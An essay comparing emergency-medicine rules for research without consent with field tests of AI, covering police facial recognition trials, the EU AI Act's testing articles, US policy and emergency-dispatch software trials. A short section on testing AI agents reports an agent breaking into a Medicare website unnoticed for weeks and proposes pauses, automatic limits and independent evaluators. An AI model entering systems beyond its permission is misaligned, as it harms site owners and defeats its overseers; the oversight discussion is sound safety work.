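British Transport Police had scanned half a million faces by late September 2026 and had made no arrests directly from the scans. At the arrest rate the Metropolitan Police reported for Croydon, it would have made about 185. If the true rate at the railway stations had been even one arrest per 167,000 faces, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one arrest by then.

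A futility rule would probably have ended this trial before the force extended it to the Underground. The force could argue that more wanted people might pass through Underground stations, or that it was testing the technology's performance and not trying to make arrests. Either could be a good reason to continue if the force had planned for it. But extending a trial after disappointing results brings back the problem of repeated looks, because a force that continues until it makes an arrest will probably make one eventually, even if the cameras contribute little.

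### Harms that leave no record

Missed matches trigger no alert, so the force could count them only by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them through the crowd, as in Berlin. A small exercise could be enough. If the software recognised volunteers on 90 of 100 walks past the cameras, the true rate would probably lie between 83% and 94%. The volunteers should vary in age, sex and skin colour, and some should wear hats or glasses or look at their phones, as ordinary passengers do. If the officers did not know who the volunteers were, the exercise would also show how often they dismissed a correct match. The officers would need a way to confirm early in a stop that someone was a volunteer.

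The cameras also cannot record people who stay away because of them. Someone might take a longer route home, skip a protest or avoid a clinic near the station. Counting passengers would help only if many people did this. If 1% of a station's 50,000 daily passengers stayed away, the drop of 500 could easily be lost in normal daily variation. Switching the cameras on in randomly chosen weeks would make a small drop easier to detect, but would not explain it.

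Researchers could ask people why they had changed their plans, but would need to reach them away from the station. People with insecure immigration status might be among the most likely to stay away and the least likely to answer, so a community group they trusted could ask them without taking names. The committee could not calculate a precise stopping limit from such answers, but it could recommend moving the cameras if, for example, patients said they were missing appointments.

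### Tests of AI agents

A committee that meets once or twice a year, as many medical committees do, could not supervise an AI agent that might break into a website within minutes. OpenAI's security team may have taken up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, during which the agent could have entered many other sites.

In short trials, patients may finish treatment before a monitoring committee has time to meet. The FDA suggests that researchers build in pauses, for instance before raising the dose, so that the committee can check the results so far. An AI developer could similarly pause before giving an agent more access, such as when moving it from a sealed network to the open internet, while independent reviewers examine the records of what it has done. Between these pauses, the developer would need automatic limits. For example, an attempt to get past a login without permission could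 end the run and alert a person immediately.

Outside evaluators could do this work if they had enough access and authority. They would need the full records, because a company that chose the extracts could unintentionally leave out the worst incidents. The company might have good reason to remove trade secrets or details of an unrepaired security flaw from the published report, but the evaluators should be free to say that it had removed something and whether this affected their conclusions. They would also need the power to pause a test, or at least direct contact with a regulator who could. If they could only publish their findings afterwards, they would be more like auditors than a data monitoring committee.

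## What the law requires when AI is tested without consent

Few laws let anyone outside a police force or an AI company stop a test. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those for policing, border control, hiring and public benefits. Before testing one of these systems in real conditions, the tester usually needs a regulator's approval and the informed consent of the people involved, though the police do not have to ask for consent in some cases. The Act does not cover tests in Britain, which is still working out its own law on facial recognition.

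### Consent under the AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers field tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a controlled scheme that a public authority runs for trying out new AI. The provider (the company or public body that developed the system or had it developed) must write a plan setting out the test's aims, methods, location, duration and participants, and how the provider will monitor it. The provider must submit this plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance. A regulator reading a plan with aims as vague as those of South Wales Police could have asked for more specific ones.

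Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires testers to tell people, before asking for their consent, the test's purpose, how long they will be in it, whom to contact, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. People may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The tester must record the date of each person's consent and give them a copy, so a sign at a station entrance would not be enough.

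Surprisingly, the list requires the tester to describe any "possible inconvenience" but does not mention risks, which are central to consent in medicine. A risk such as wrongful arrest is more than an inconvenience, and a careful regulator could insist that the tester explain such risks anyway, since people cannot give informed consent without knowing what might happen to them.

Anyone who leaves a test can have their personal data deleted at once, unlike a patient who leaves an American drug trial. Agreeing to a test is also separate from agreeing to the use of one's data under data protection law, according to *Recital 141* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. A police force that is allowed to test a system on people without their agreement therefore still needs a legal basis for processing data about their faces.

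### What the police exception allows

Police may test a high-risk system without consent if asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have "any negative effect on the subjects", and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

The London trials of live facial recognition would have failed the first condition when officers detained a schoolboy because of a false match. A correct match that led to an arrest would seem to fail it too, since the condition covers the test's outcome as well as the test itself, and being arrested is a negative effect. The police could reply that the arrest results from a warrant, but without the test the person would have walked on.

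The second condition supports this strict reading. The police might need to keep the match as evidence to prosecute someone they had found with the cameras, but the Act requires them to delete it. Together, the two conditions seem to allow only silent tests, in which nobody acts on the software's alerts.

Even a silent test interferes with people's privacy. If that alone counted as a negative effect, the exception could never apply to facial recognition, so a court would probably look for a more concrete effect, such as a stop, a refusal of entry or a mark on someone's record. Stopping a person for avoiding the cameras, as some London officers were inclined to do, would surely count.

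A silent test can show how well the software matches faces, but not whether the cameras help the police catch anyone, because nobody follows up the alerts. A regulator might ask why volunteers would not be enough to test the matching. If volunteers were enough, asking for consent would not prevent the test, and the exception would not apply.

Volunteers alone cannot show how often facial recognition software mistakes strangers for people on the watchlist. If it wrongly flags one face in 6,000, then 300 volunteers who each walk past once have only about a 5% chance of producing a single false alert. A police force could solve this by putting only volunteers on the watchlist and scanning the whole crowd, because every alert for anyone else would then be false. The force would also avoid recognising someone wanted for murder during a silent test and having to let them go.

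The law is less clear about when the police must delete the data. "After the test is performed" could mean after each scan or after the whole test, which may last up to a year. Keeping a crowd's faces for a year would be hard to justify, but deleting every image immediately would leave an outside reviewer with nothing to check. A sensible compromise would be to delete non-matching faces immediately, let the reviewer examine the alerts, and then keep only totals that cannot identify anyone.

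The exception does not override the Act's bans either. For example, the police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

### Borders and benefit offices

The consent exception mentions only law enforcement, while Article 60's rule on registering tests also mentions migration, asylum and border control. EU lawmakers therefore appear to have left border agencies out of the exception deliberately, so a border agency testing a lie detector or age estimation software in the EU should have to ask each person for consent.

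Some agencies might try to use the exception anyway. The Act defines law enforcement by its purpose, which includes preventing and detecting crime and protecting public security, and in some EU countries border guards are police officers. Border guards looking for people smugglers in a crowd would have a plausible case, but their case would be much weaker if they were estimating an asylum seeker's age to decide where that person should live. An officer can also easily ask one person at a desk for consent, and asking would rarely prevent the test.

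An asylum seeker may not be able to consent freely. If so, a strict regulator would have to refuse the test, even if the software might have kept some children out of adult accommodation. An agency could improve its case by not telling the officers who decide asylum claims whether each person agreed to the test. Article 60 also requires "appropriate" protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it does not mention people who are vulnerable because a government is deciding whether they may stay.

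A border agency must give each person the test's EU registration number. But border tests, like police tests, go into the non-public section of the EU database, so a traveller cannot use the number to look up the test.

The consent rule would also make it harder for a city to repeat Amsterdam's pilot of software for finding welfare fraud. The city would normally have to ask applicants for consent, and those who were cheating would be the most likely to refuse, so it would be testing the software on an unusually honest group. It could use old applications instead, but might then miss biases, as Amsterdam's laboratory test did. The Act is stricter here than the American emergency rule because, outside law enforcement, it offers no way to run a useful test without consent.

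### The Act and the emergency rule compared

| | EU AI Act, Article 60 | US emergency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless national law requires an answer | A review board, an independent doctor and the FDA, in writing |
| Risk to people who have not consented | No negative effect | Reasonable, given their condition and the prospect of benefit |
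| Time limit | Six months, plus a possible six more | None fixed; the PAMPer plasma trial ran for over three years |
| Public information | Police and border tests go in a non-public register | The sponsor publishes plans, risks and results |
| Community consultation | Not required | Required before the trial |
| Monitoring | The provider and the body using the system | Includes an independent data monitoring committee |

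The Act's weakest point is that a regulator's silence can count as approval. When police test a system without consent, the regulator may be the only outsider who examines the plan beforehand, and a busy office could let a bad test through by missing a deadline. Article 60 does not require an ethical review, though other laws that require one still apply. Countries can prevent approval by silence by requiring an explicit answer from the regulator.

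A provider can also extend a test beyond the six-month limit for a second six months. It has to notify the regulator in advance and explain why, but does not need new approval. British Transport Police could have extended its station trial this way. Moving the trial into the Underground would probably have required a new plan, since a plan must specify where a test will take place. Article 60 sets no minimum gap between tests, so a provider could run one after another.

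The people watching the test must have suitable training and enough authority to do their job, but they work for organisations that may want the test to succeed. The regulator can inspect without warning and, under Article 76 of the Act, can order changes or end the test. A data monitoring committee has less power but reviews the results regularly, whereas a regulator may not look until something goes wrong.

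The provider must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger. If it cannot reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. This works for a sudden accident but would be less useful against false alerts that build up slowly, none of them serious enough to report. The provider must also tell the regulator how the test turned out, but Article 60 does not require it to tell the people tested.

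People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. An officer can disregard an alert, and a welfare office can correct a wrong decision, but nobody can undo a frightening stop in the street. Someone harmed in this way may be able to claim damages. Article 60 makes the provider liable for harm during a test, but only under existing EU and national law, so it does not guarantee compensation.

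### When a pilot is not a test

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

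Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026 because the delay does not cover it. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* makes that day the general starting date and postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the rules on testing are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* also records this date for Article 60.

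A company could still argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. This argument is weak because Article 60 refers directly to the Act's lists of systems and products. If the company were right, Article 60 would also have nothing to regulate until December 2027.

Under the Act, the European Commission is supposed to adopt detailed rules on what a testing plan must contain, but it does not appear to have done so, which leaves regulators with less guidance than intended. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included procedures for general-purpose models and rules for sandboxes. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* had invited comments on draft sandbox rules until 13 January,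 but those rules are separate from the ones on testing plans. Until the Commission acts, one country's regulator might demand a clear measure of success from a police force while another accepts a vague promise to evaluate the technology.

The Act leaves a larger gap because Article 60 covers a system only before the provider puts it on the EU market or into service, and police forces often try out finished products. If a company has already sold its facial recognition software to a force in one EU country, a force in another that buys the same product for a six-month pilot is probably using it rather than testing it in the legal sense. The second force would then not need the approval or consent that Article 60 requires, even if it called the pilot a trial and the public could see no difference.

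Until December 2027, public bodies have a perverse incentive to deploy an AI system without formally testing it first. A formal test needs a plan, a regulator's approval and usually consent, while ordinary use does not yet have to meet the main duties for high-risk systems. If a public body puts a system into service before then, it generally has until August 2030 to comply with those duties, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime. Data protection law and the Act's bans still limit what the police can do, but the police have little reason to run a formal test first.

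Under the Act's definition, a field test is exempt from the duties for systems in service only if it meets all the conditions for testing. A provider that ignores those conditions may therefore be treated as having put the system into service. This will have serious consequences once those duties apply. For now it has little effect, though countries may still impose penalties for breaking Article 60 itself.

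### Cars and other products

The July regulation also allowed more kinds of field test. Article 60 originally covered only stand-alone systems, but it now includes AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. A new provision, *Art. 60a AI Act*, covers products that have their own EU safety regimes, including cars, trains, aircraft and, since July, machinery. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that wider testing would benefit major European industries, including carmakers.

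Under Article 60a, each country decides whether to allow these tests. If it does, it must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission before using it. The tester and the responsible authority have to agree on a testing plan, which is better than treating the authority's silence as approval. The framework must also include Article 60's rules on consent, time limits, incidents and liability, but not its rule on registration.

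It also does not have to include the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's output. Omitting this condition makes sense for a car that has to brake in a fraction of a second, since nobody can reverse a collision. But the omission also removes a general duty to ensure someone can override the system, and leaves the matter to each country and the product's safety rules.

Authorities in countries that allow the tests must cooperate to "remove any practical obstacles", including rules that restrict access to public infrastructure. This could help a carmaker that needs permission from a city, a road agency and a transport ministry, but it also puts pressure on officials who might have reason to object. A city should be able to argue that keeping test cars away from a school is a safety measure rather than an obstacle, because the framework must ensure a high level of protection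 for health and safety. Existing product rules still apply, but may have to be set aside where a test would otherwise be impossible.

Article 60a leaves unclear whose consent a tester needs, because the Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in a test. If that includes every pedestrian near a driverless car, the tester would need consent from everyone on the street, which would make testing impossible for carmakers. If it includes only the people in the car, a pedestrian like Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Arizona, would have no right to refuse or withdraw.

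Regulators will probably choose the narrower meaning so that tests can go ahead. But the police exception suggests the broader one, because it would hardly be needed unless people could be subjects of a test without choosing to take part. One possible solution is to count as subjects only the people about whom the system makes a prediction or decision. That would include everyone whose face a police camera compares with a watchlist, but also every pedestrian whose path a car predicts. The Commission could settle this in its rules on testing plans, preferably by giving bystanders protections that do not depend on consent.

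### The United States

American law protects patients in emergency trials much better than it protects people in AI pilots. The FDA's rules apply to trials of drugs and medical devices regardless of who pays for them, so they covered Northfield's trial of a blood substitute. The general federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, mainly cover research that a federal agency conducts or funds. They usually don't cover a facial recognition pilot that a city police department pays for itself.

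A federally funded pilot may still fall outside the rules, because they define research narrowly and exclude criminal justice data. Under that definition, a police department that runs a rigorous trial so that other departments can learn from it is more likely to need a review board's approval than one that tries the software for a few months and keeps the results to itself. University researchers who interviewed residents about the pilot would probably need approval for the interviews, but their review board would have no authority over the cameras.

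The Common Rule also exempts federally supported research and demonstration projects that study public benefit programmes, including possible changes to how people obtain benefits. An American version of Amsterdam's pilot might qualify, and would then need neither a review board nor the applicants' consent under these rules. The responsible federal agency would have to list the project on a public website before it began. There is a reasonable case for exempting changes to forms and office procedures, since governments could hardly improve them if every applicant had to agree first. The case is much less convincing for software that picks out people to investigate for fraud.

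The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set separate rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in a memorandum issued on 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, mainly systems whose output serves as a basis for important decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance and give humans a meaningful opportunity to intervene.

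Agencies must also offer a remedy or an appeal to people affected by an AI system's decisions, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for taking a badly performing system out of use until the problem is fixed, and to stop using a system if its risks cannot be properly reduced. Agencies had a year to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

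An appeal would help a traveller wrongly flagged by border software, but none of these duties lets the traveller refuse to be part of a test. The duty to test before deployment could even lead to more field tests on people who have not consented, unless agencies use volunteers or silent tests. A plan for withdrawing a failing system also differs from a stopping rule, because the agency can decide what counts as failure after seeing the results.

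Agencies can waive some of the requirements, but they must report each waiver to OMB and publish it with their reasons. In this respect, the American policy is more open than the EU's register of police and border tests. The published reasons would also give a court or a member of Congress something to challenge.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. People scanned during a city police department's pilot have to rely on state law or a local ordinance like Oakland's, and most American cities have no such ordinance.

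## Where the comparison with emergency medicine holds and where it breaks

Where the law leaves gaps, police forces and companies have to work out for themselves what they owe the people they test. Emergency medicine is a tempting precedent. The argument from it goes like this:

1. Researchers may test an emergency treatment on people who have not consented if the trial meets the entry conditions and adds the safeguards.
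2. This is acceptable because doctors need the knowledge, researchers have no time to ask anyone, and the trial may help the patients in it.
3. Some AI tests resemble emergency trials in these ways.
4. Those AI tests may therefore go ahead without consent if they add the same safeguards.

The comparison also supports a more modest argument, that people tested without their consent are owed protection, whether or not the test is acceptable. Emergency researchers must consult the public, publish their plans and accept independent monitoring even when a trial might save a patient's life. A police force testing cameras on people who gain little from the test, and whom it could have asked for consent, surely owes them at least as much care. Most differences between a trauma centre and a railway station do not weaken this argument, and some strengthen it, whereas a single important difference can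 defeat the argument that the test is permissible.

### Listening for cardiac arrest

The comparison is closest for software that listens to emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the caller may not realise it, so the dispatcher has to work it out from the caller's description and then explain how to do chest compressions. The patient is unconscious and will usually die within minutes without help.

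*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Copenhagen of software that estimated, second by second during emergency calls, how likely a cardiac arrest was. The software analysed about 169,000 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654, mainly because most of the others turned out not to involve a cardiac arrest.

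Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). Chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about two percentage points worse to seven points better. Dispatchers were also no faster with the alert. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point improvement, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised more than 90% of arrests. The trial therefore could not rule out a smaller benefit that would still save lives.

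Across all the calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The dispatchers did better in the trial because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. But more than four in five of the software's alerts were false, and dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen. An earlier study had measured the software's accuracy on recorded calls, but researchers needed a live trial to find out how little the alerts would change what dispatchers did.

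The researchers treated the dispatchers as the participants and obtained their written consent, but reported none from callers or patients. The regional ethics committee decided that the trial did not need its approval. The researchers registered the trial publicly only in August 2019, almost a year after it began. This was light oversight for a trial in which lives were at stake. In the group without alerts, dispatchers missed 32 arrests that the software had flagged. The researchers could defend withholding those alerts because nobody knew whether they would help, but a bereaved family might still have wanted to know that an alert had been withheld.

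A newer Swedish trial came closer to the American rule. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software that helps dispatchers decide who gets the next ambulance when several less urgent patients are waiting. The ethics authority exempted the researchers from asking for consent beforehand, but patients could decline afterwards. A data monitoring committee watched for harm to patients and for any drop in the software's accuracy. When accuracy seemed to be slipping early in the study, the researchers retrained the software.

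In 1,245 such situations, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it, judging by the vital signs crews later measured. That is about one more correct choice in every 17. The result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers stopped before the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

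A drug can offer one patient the prospect of direct benefit without harming another, but if software moves one patient up the queue for an ambulance, somebody else waits longer.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only these two randomised trials. They rated the Swedish one at high risk of bias and saw no consistent improvement across the two. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data. Emergency services that want to use this software need better evidence, as the argument for permission assumes.

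### People who could refuse

*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* points out that treating someone without consent in an emergency does not necessarily violate their autonomy, because they may be unconscious or too panicked to decide. But most commuters scanned at a station can decide, and some would refuse. If one in ten of British Transport Police's 500,000 scans was of someone who would have refused, the force made 50,000 scans against people's wishes.

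The force can answer that it had no practical way to ask such a crowd for consent. Mollen calls this the identification problem. Researchers can meet many of their obligations only if they know whom a test affects, and in a public place they often do not. If they cannot identify these people, they also have trouble letting them withdraw, compensating them for harm or explaining the test to them afterwards.

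This is a poor excuse, because it takes several protections away from people in the crowd at once. Mollen also quotes the political scientists McDermott and Hatemi, who think researchers give up on asking too easily: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." They suggest phone notifications, billboards and radio announcements. These would only inform people, not obtain their consent, but anyone who objected could then try to stay away.

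How easily people can stay away from a test depends on what else they would have to give up. Once a test begins on a street, people can no longer walk down it without being research subjects, which Mollen calls coupling. They give up little by avoiding one street among many, but much more by avoiding the only station near their work. A test that is a condition of entering a country leaves hardly any choice. Mollen thinks that the more important the choice is, the more suspicious we should be of the test. A police force could apply this by preferring stations with several entrances and leaving some entrances without cameras.

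### Who benefits

The emergency rule requires a prospect of benefit for the person enrolled. Most people who walk past a police camera get nothing from the scan, and a wanted person is worse off if the software identifies them.

Almost any useful trial benefits society in some way, so the condition would exclude hardly anything if such a benefit were enough to meet it. Defenders of the cameras would be relying on a benefit of this kind if they said that everyone in the crowd gains when the police catch dangerous people. According to Joh, the commission that wrote the Belmont Report thought that potential social benefits alone might not justify promising but risky research.

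The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Mollen cites, describes two ways to weigh risks. One compares the total risks to everybody with the total benefits, and the other compares each person's risks with that same person's benefits. Suppose police scan 100,000 people in a trial, arrest one violent man and wrongly stop ten people. The total benefits could well outweigh the total risks, but the benefits to each of the ten people stopped would not outweigh that person's risks. The emergency rule is closer to the individual comparison, while police forces usually argue from totals.

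Most people would not see a murderer's loss of freedom as an argument against the cameras. The criminal law entitles the police to arrest him, but research ethics does not let a researcher harm participants because they deserve it. A police force that wants to make arrests during a test therefore needs some other justification for them.

### Care and coercion

A doctor who runs a trial still has a duty to care for the patient, while a police officer who runs a camera trial may detain the people in it. The contrast is not absolute, because doctors in trials want results as well as healthy patients, and police officers have a duty to protect the public. The ketamine studies in Minneapolis showed how closely medical research and policing can be linked. The two settings differ most clearly in how they treat objections. Patients who objected were kept out of the PAMPer trial, whereas some London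 officers became suspicious of people who objected.

British police forces' traditional claim to police "by consent" does not answer the objection. Kirchmaier and O'Connell (2026) explain in *Peelian principles renewed* that this means general public approval of police power, which the police have to keep earning, not everyone's approval of every police action. A commuter who supports the police in this sense has no more agreed to a camera trial than a patient who trusts hospitals has agreed to a drug trial. They add that approval varies between communities, partly because of past discrimination, so a force may have the least approval from the people it most often stops.

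### Alternatives to testing on the public

An emergency researcher often has no substitute for the unconscious patient. An AI developer can often use volunteers, recorded footage or a silent test.

These alternatives are not always enough, as the Copenhagen trial showed. People may ignore good advice from a computer or follow bad advice. Kirchmaier and O'Connell warn that officers who have to review large numbers of AI decisions soon start to approve them without real scrutiny. Tests with volunteers or old recordings cannot show which will happen during a busy shift.

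But this justifies testing on the public only after the alternatives have failed to answer the question. The Copenhagen team had tested its software on past calls, and it ran a silent test alongside the live one by hiding half of the alerts. A police force that has never tested its cameras on volunteers cannot claim that it needs to scan the public.

### Small harms

For most people a scan is a very small burden. They put up with larger ones without being asked, for example when a council changes a road layout to see whether traffic improves. Requiring the full emergency procedure for every such experiment would be excessive.

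This reply works when the harm is small for everyone and easy to reverse. It is less convincing when a few people bear most of it, or when nobody can trace it. Joh describes a Chicago police programme that scored people on how likely they were to commit or suffer gun violence. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including most of the city's black men in their twenties, and officers visited some people with high scores at home. The city's inspector general found the scores unreliable and thought they might have led to harsher charges after later arrests.

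A score on a police computer affects people only when someone acts on it, and a person who faced a harsher charge because of it would have had great difficulty proving that. Researchers in a drug trial can at least count deaths and compare them between groups. The difficulty of counting harms is a reason to monitor more closely.

### What happens after the test

Police pilots of AI systems, unlike trials of new drugs, do not have to satisfy a regulator before routine use begins. This difference has limited importance, because a trial can be ethical without leading to a licensing decision. Some trials under the emergency exception, including the ESETT seizure trial and the RSI sedation trial, compared drugs that doctors were already using, and no licence depended on the results.

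The test still needs to be able to change what happens next. The seizure researchers published a result that doctors anywhere could use, even though it did not show that any of the drugs was better. If a police force intends to buy the cameras whatever the result, people bear the burdens of the test for nothing. The force could avoid this by stating beforehand which result would end the project and letting an outside body decide whether that result had occurred.

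### From railway tracks to the border

The entry conditions give different answers for different AI tests.

| Test | Is a life at risk? | Is there time to ask? | Could it help the person tested? | Could volunteers or recordings replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to emergency calls | Yes, in a cardiac arrest | No | Yes | Only in the early stages |
| Spotting a person on railway tracks | Yes, if someone falls | No | Yes, if they fall | Largely |
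| Driverless cars | Yes, partly because of the test | Not for pedestrians | Uncertain | Partly |
| Scanning for a missing child | Sometimes, for the child | Not for the child | Only the child | Largely |
| Scanning for suspects | Rarely, for those scanned | Often, if police plan ahead | Rarely | For matching, but not for arrests |
| Detecting lies at a border | No | Yes | Rarely | Not convincingly |

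The emergency rule also requires existing treatments to be unproven or unsatisfactory. Whether a test of an AI system meets this requirement depends on the place as well as the technology. For example, a station with doors along the platform edge has little need for software that spots people on the tracks.

At a station without such doors, testing this software is almost as easy to defend as the emergency-call trial. Someone who has fallen may be injured or unconscious, and an alert could stop the train. Falls are so rare that asking every passenger in advance would be pointless. The software doesn't need to identify anyone, so the other people on the platform give up little privacy. The operator could first put a dummy on the tracks after the last train, and then run the software during the day without sending alerts, to count false alarms. Sudden braking can injure passengers, so at first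 staff should check each alert before a train is stopped, if there is time.

Driverless cars are harder to judge because the test can endanger a pedestrian who was otherwise safe, whereas an emergency patient is already dying when the researchers arrive. But human drivers also kill pedestrians. If experts are genuinely uncertain whether the test car is more dangerous than an ordinary one, meeting it is not clearly worse for the pedestrian, much as random assignment to one of two treatments is not clearly worse for a patient. Uber's test car in Arizona could not meet this standard with its factory-fitted emergency braking turned off. Even a car that met it would offer most pedestrians no direct benefit, so the case for testing has to rest on a low risk and a regulator's permission.

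In a search for a missing child, the child may meet most of the conditions. Their life could be in danger, nobody can reach them to ask for consent, and they would benefit if the software found them. But the police would have to scan thousands of other people to find one child, whereas everyone enrolled in an emergency trial has the dangerous condition. Some missing teenagers have also run away from violence at home, and sending them back could harm them.

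If a child is in immediate danger, the police are trying to rescue someone rather than do research, and they may reasonably use a tool that nobody has fully tested. But it would be better to find out before an emergency whether the software often misses children, and the force could do this by testing it with young volunteers whose parents had agreed.

A search for suspects meets few of the conditions, even if the suspects are very dangerous. The people scanned are not in a medical emergency, most could choose whether to be scanned if the police warned them in time, and the test offers them no particular benefit. The police's one good argument is that a trial with volunteers cannot show how many wanted people the cameras would help to catch. That makes a live trial useful, but usefulness is only one of the conditions. The EU's rule that a test without consent must have no negative effect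 on its subjects leads to much the same result, since it seems to allow only silent tests.

The border lie detector fits the emergency rule worst. Travellers have time to listen to an explanation, but many cannot safely refuse, and volunteers are a poor substitute for them. A silent test at a real border would avoid influencing the officers, but researchers would often be unable to tell who had lied. It is hard to see how such a trial could answer its research question, which the emergency rule requires it to do.

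### How much of research ethics to borrow

Joh wants to apply the Belmont Report's principles to police technology. The police would have to take account of what people choose (respect for persons), reduce harm and increase benefits (beneficence), and ask who bears the burden (justice). She does not propose applying the technical rules of review boards to the police. Her main complaint is that efforts to make algorithms accountable usually focus on fixing the technology and give too little attention to the people it has already harmed.

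One of Joh's examples is Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 at home in front of his wife and daughter and held overnight. Facial recognition software had helped lead them to the wrong man in a theft case. Joh asks whether the police should have been using a system that made more mistakes with some races than with others.

Research ethics might not have helped Williams. The police were investigating a theft with software they already had, so there was no trial for a board to review. If every use of an unreliable tool counts as an experiment, the word loses much of its meaning. Joh's proposal works best when a police force is deciding whether to try something new, because the force can still change or abandon the plan.

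Yeung and Li focus more on what testers must do than on what to call these activities. They want tests to be responsible in three ways. Epistemic responsibility means designing the test to produce reliable results. Ethical responsibility means preventing harm and wrongdoing, which typically involves consent. Legal responsibility includes respecting rights such as privacy, even when a violation causes no visible injury.

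Their example of epistemic failure is Volkswagen, which installed software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and reduced its pollution during the test. The cars passed, but regulators did not learn how much they polluted on the road. A police trial without a clear purpose can be just as uninformative, even if nobody cheats.

Yeung and Li suggest that technology tests may have escaped the kind of oversight drug trials face partly because no recognised profession claims a social licence for them, as doctors do for medicine. Their comparison with drug testing is most useful for the order of testing, which starts in the laboratory, moves to a few volunteers and then to larger groups.

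Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of a new technology into society as an experiment. According to Yeung and Li, he thinks such experiments should help society learn as much as possible and produce reliable and relevant knowledge. Mollen draws on his work for the duties to contain harm as far as reasonably possible, compensate people and protect vulnerable people. Van de Poel recognises that it may be very hard to find and ask everyone a new technology might affect.

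His approach suits driverless cars well, because a regulator can limit them to a few streets and expand the area only if they prove safe. It is harder to apply to an AI agent on the open internet, which can reach computers in another country before anyone notices. Testing such a system in the real world may have to wait until there is a way to contain the harm.

Mollen agrees that tests in everyday settings need ethical oversight, and he finds no good reason to exempt companies and public bodies, which can harm people just as university researchers can. If ethics committees review only the universities' work, partners in a joint project could avoid review by having the company or the city do the sensitive part. But he wants new norms that fit these tests, because it is often impractical to get people's consent or let them withdraw.

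He is right that a signed form from every pedestrian is unrealistic. But testers who help write the new norms may treat requirements that are merely inconvenient as impossible. McDermott and Hatemi think ethical research in the real world should be difficult. When a norm doesn't fit a test, the tester should first try to change the test, such as by using a smaller site or recruiting volunteers.

### Testing or an untested rollout

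Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. According to Mollen, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer has argued that these tests carry different moral obligations from scientific research. A strong reason to agree is that the alternative is often an untested rollout, which may be worse.

In a study with Cornell University, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. Many people found this manipulative. But the company could have made the same change for everyone as an ordinary product decision, without measuring the effect. It seems odd to object more to a study that affected fewer people and produced some knowledge.

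The same is true of the emergency-call software. If Copenhagen's emergency service had shown the alerts to every dispatcher from the first day, few people would have called it an experiment, and the service might have gone on believing that the alerts saved many lives. A police force that has firmly decided to put cameras in 20 town centres would do better to start with ten chosen at random.

This argument depends on what would happen without the test. If the force would otherwise put cameras in all 20 towns, the trial halves the number of people scanned at first. But if it would otherwise use no cameras, the trial is the reason anyone gets scanned. Police forces may also find a full rollout easier to justify once they have run a pilot, even a weak one. The argument therefore gives an organisation a good reason to test a system, provided its right to introduce that system has been established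 on other grounds.

### Laws and bans

Some critics think only a legislature can decide whether the police may scan a crowd. The police already search homes and arrest people without consent, and these critics argue that this is legitimate because elected representatives have passed laws that limit these powers and courts enforce the limits. On this view, whether commuters consented is beside the point, and an ethics committee has no authority to approve the scanning, however expert its members are. France followed this approach when it passed a law on algorithmic video surveillance before testing the technology around the Olympics.

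Asking each person for permission would defeat the purpose of a camera meant to find people who do not want the police to find them. A law can authorise the search without their consent, while excluding minor offences, setting an end date and giving people a right to complain.

A legislature can authorise a useless test, and a majority may accept burdens that fall mainly on a minority. The English High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition without judging its merits as a policing tool. A law authorising a test therefore works best when it also requires a sound plan and an independent evaluation.

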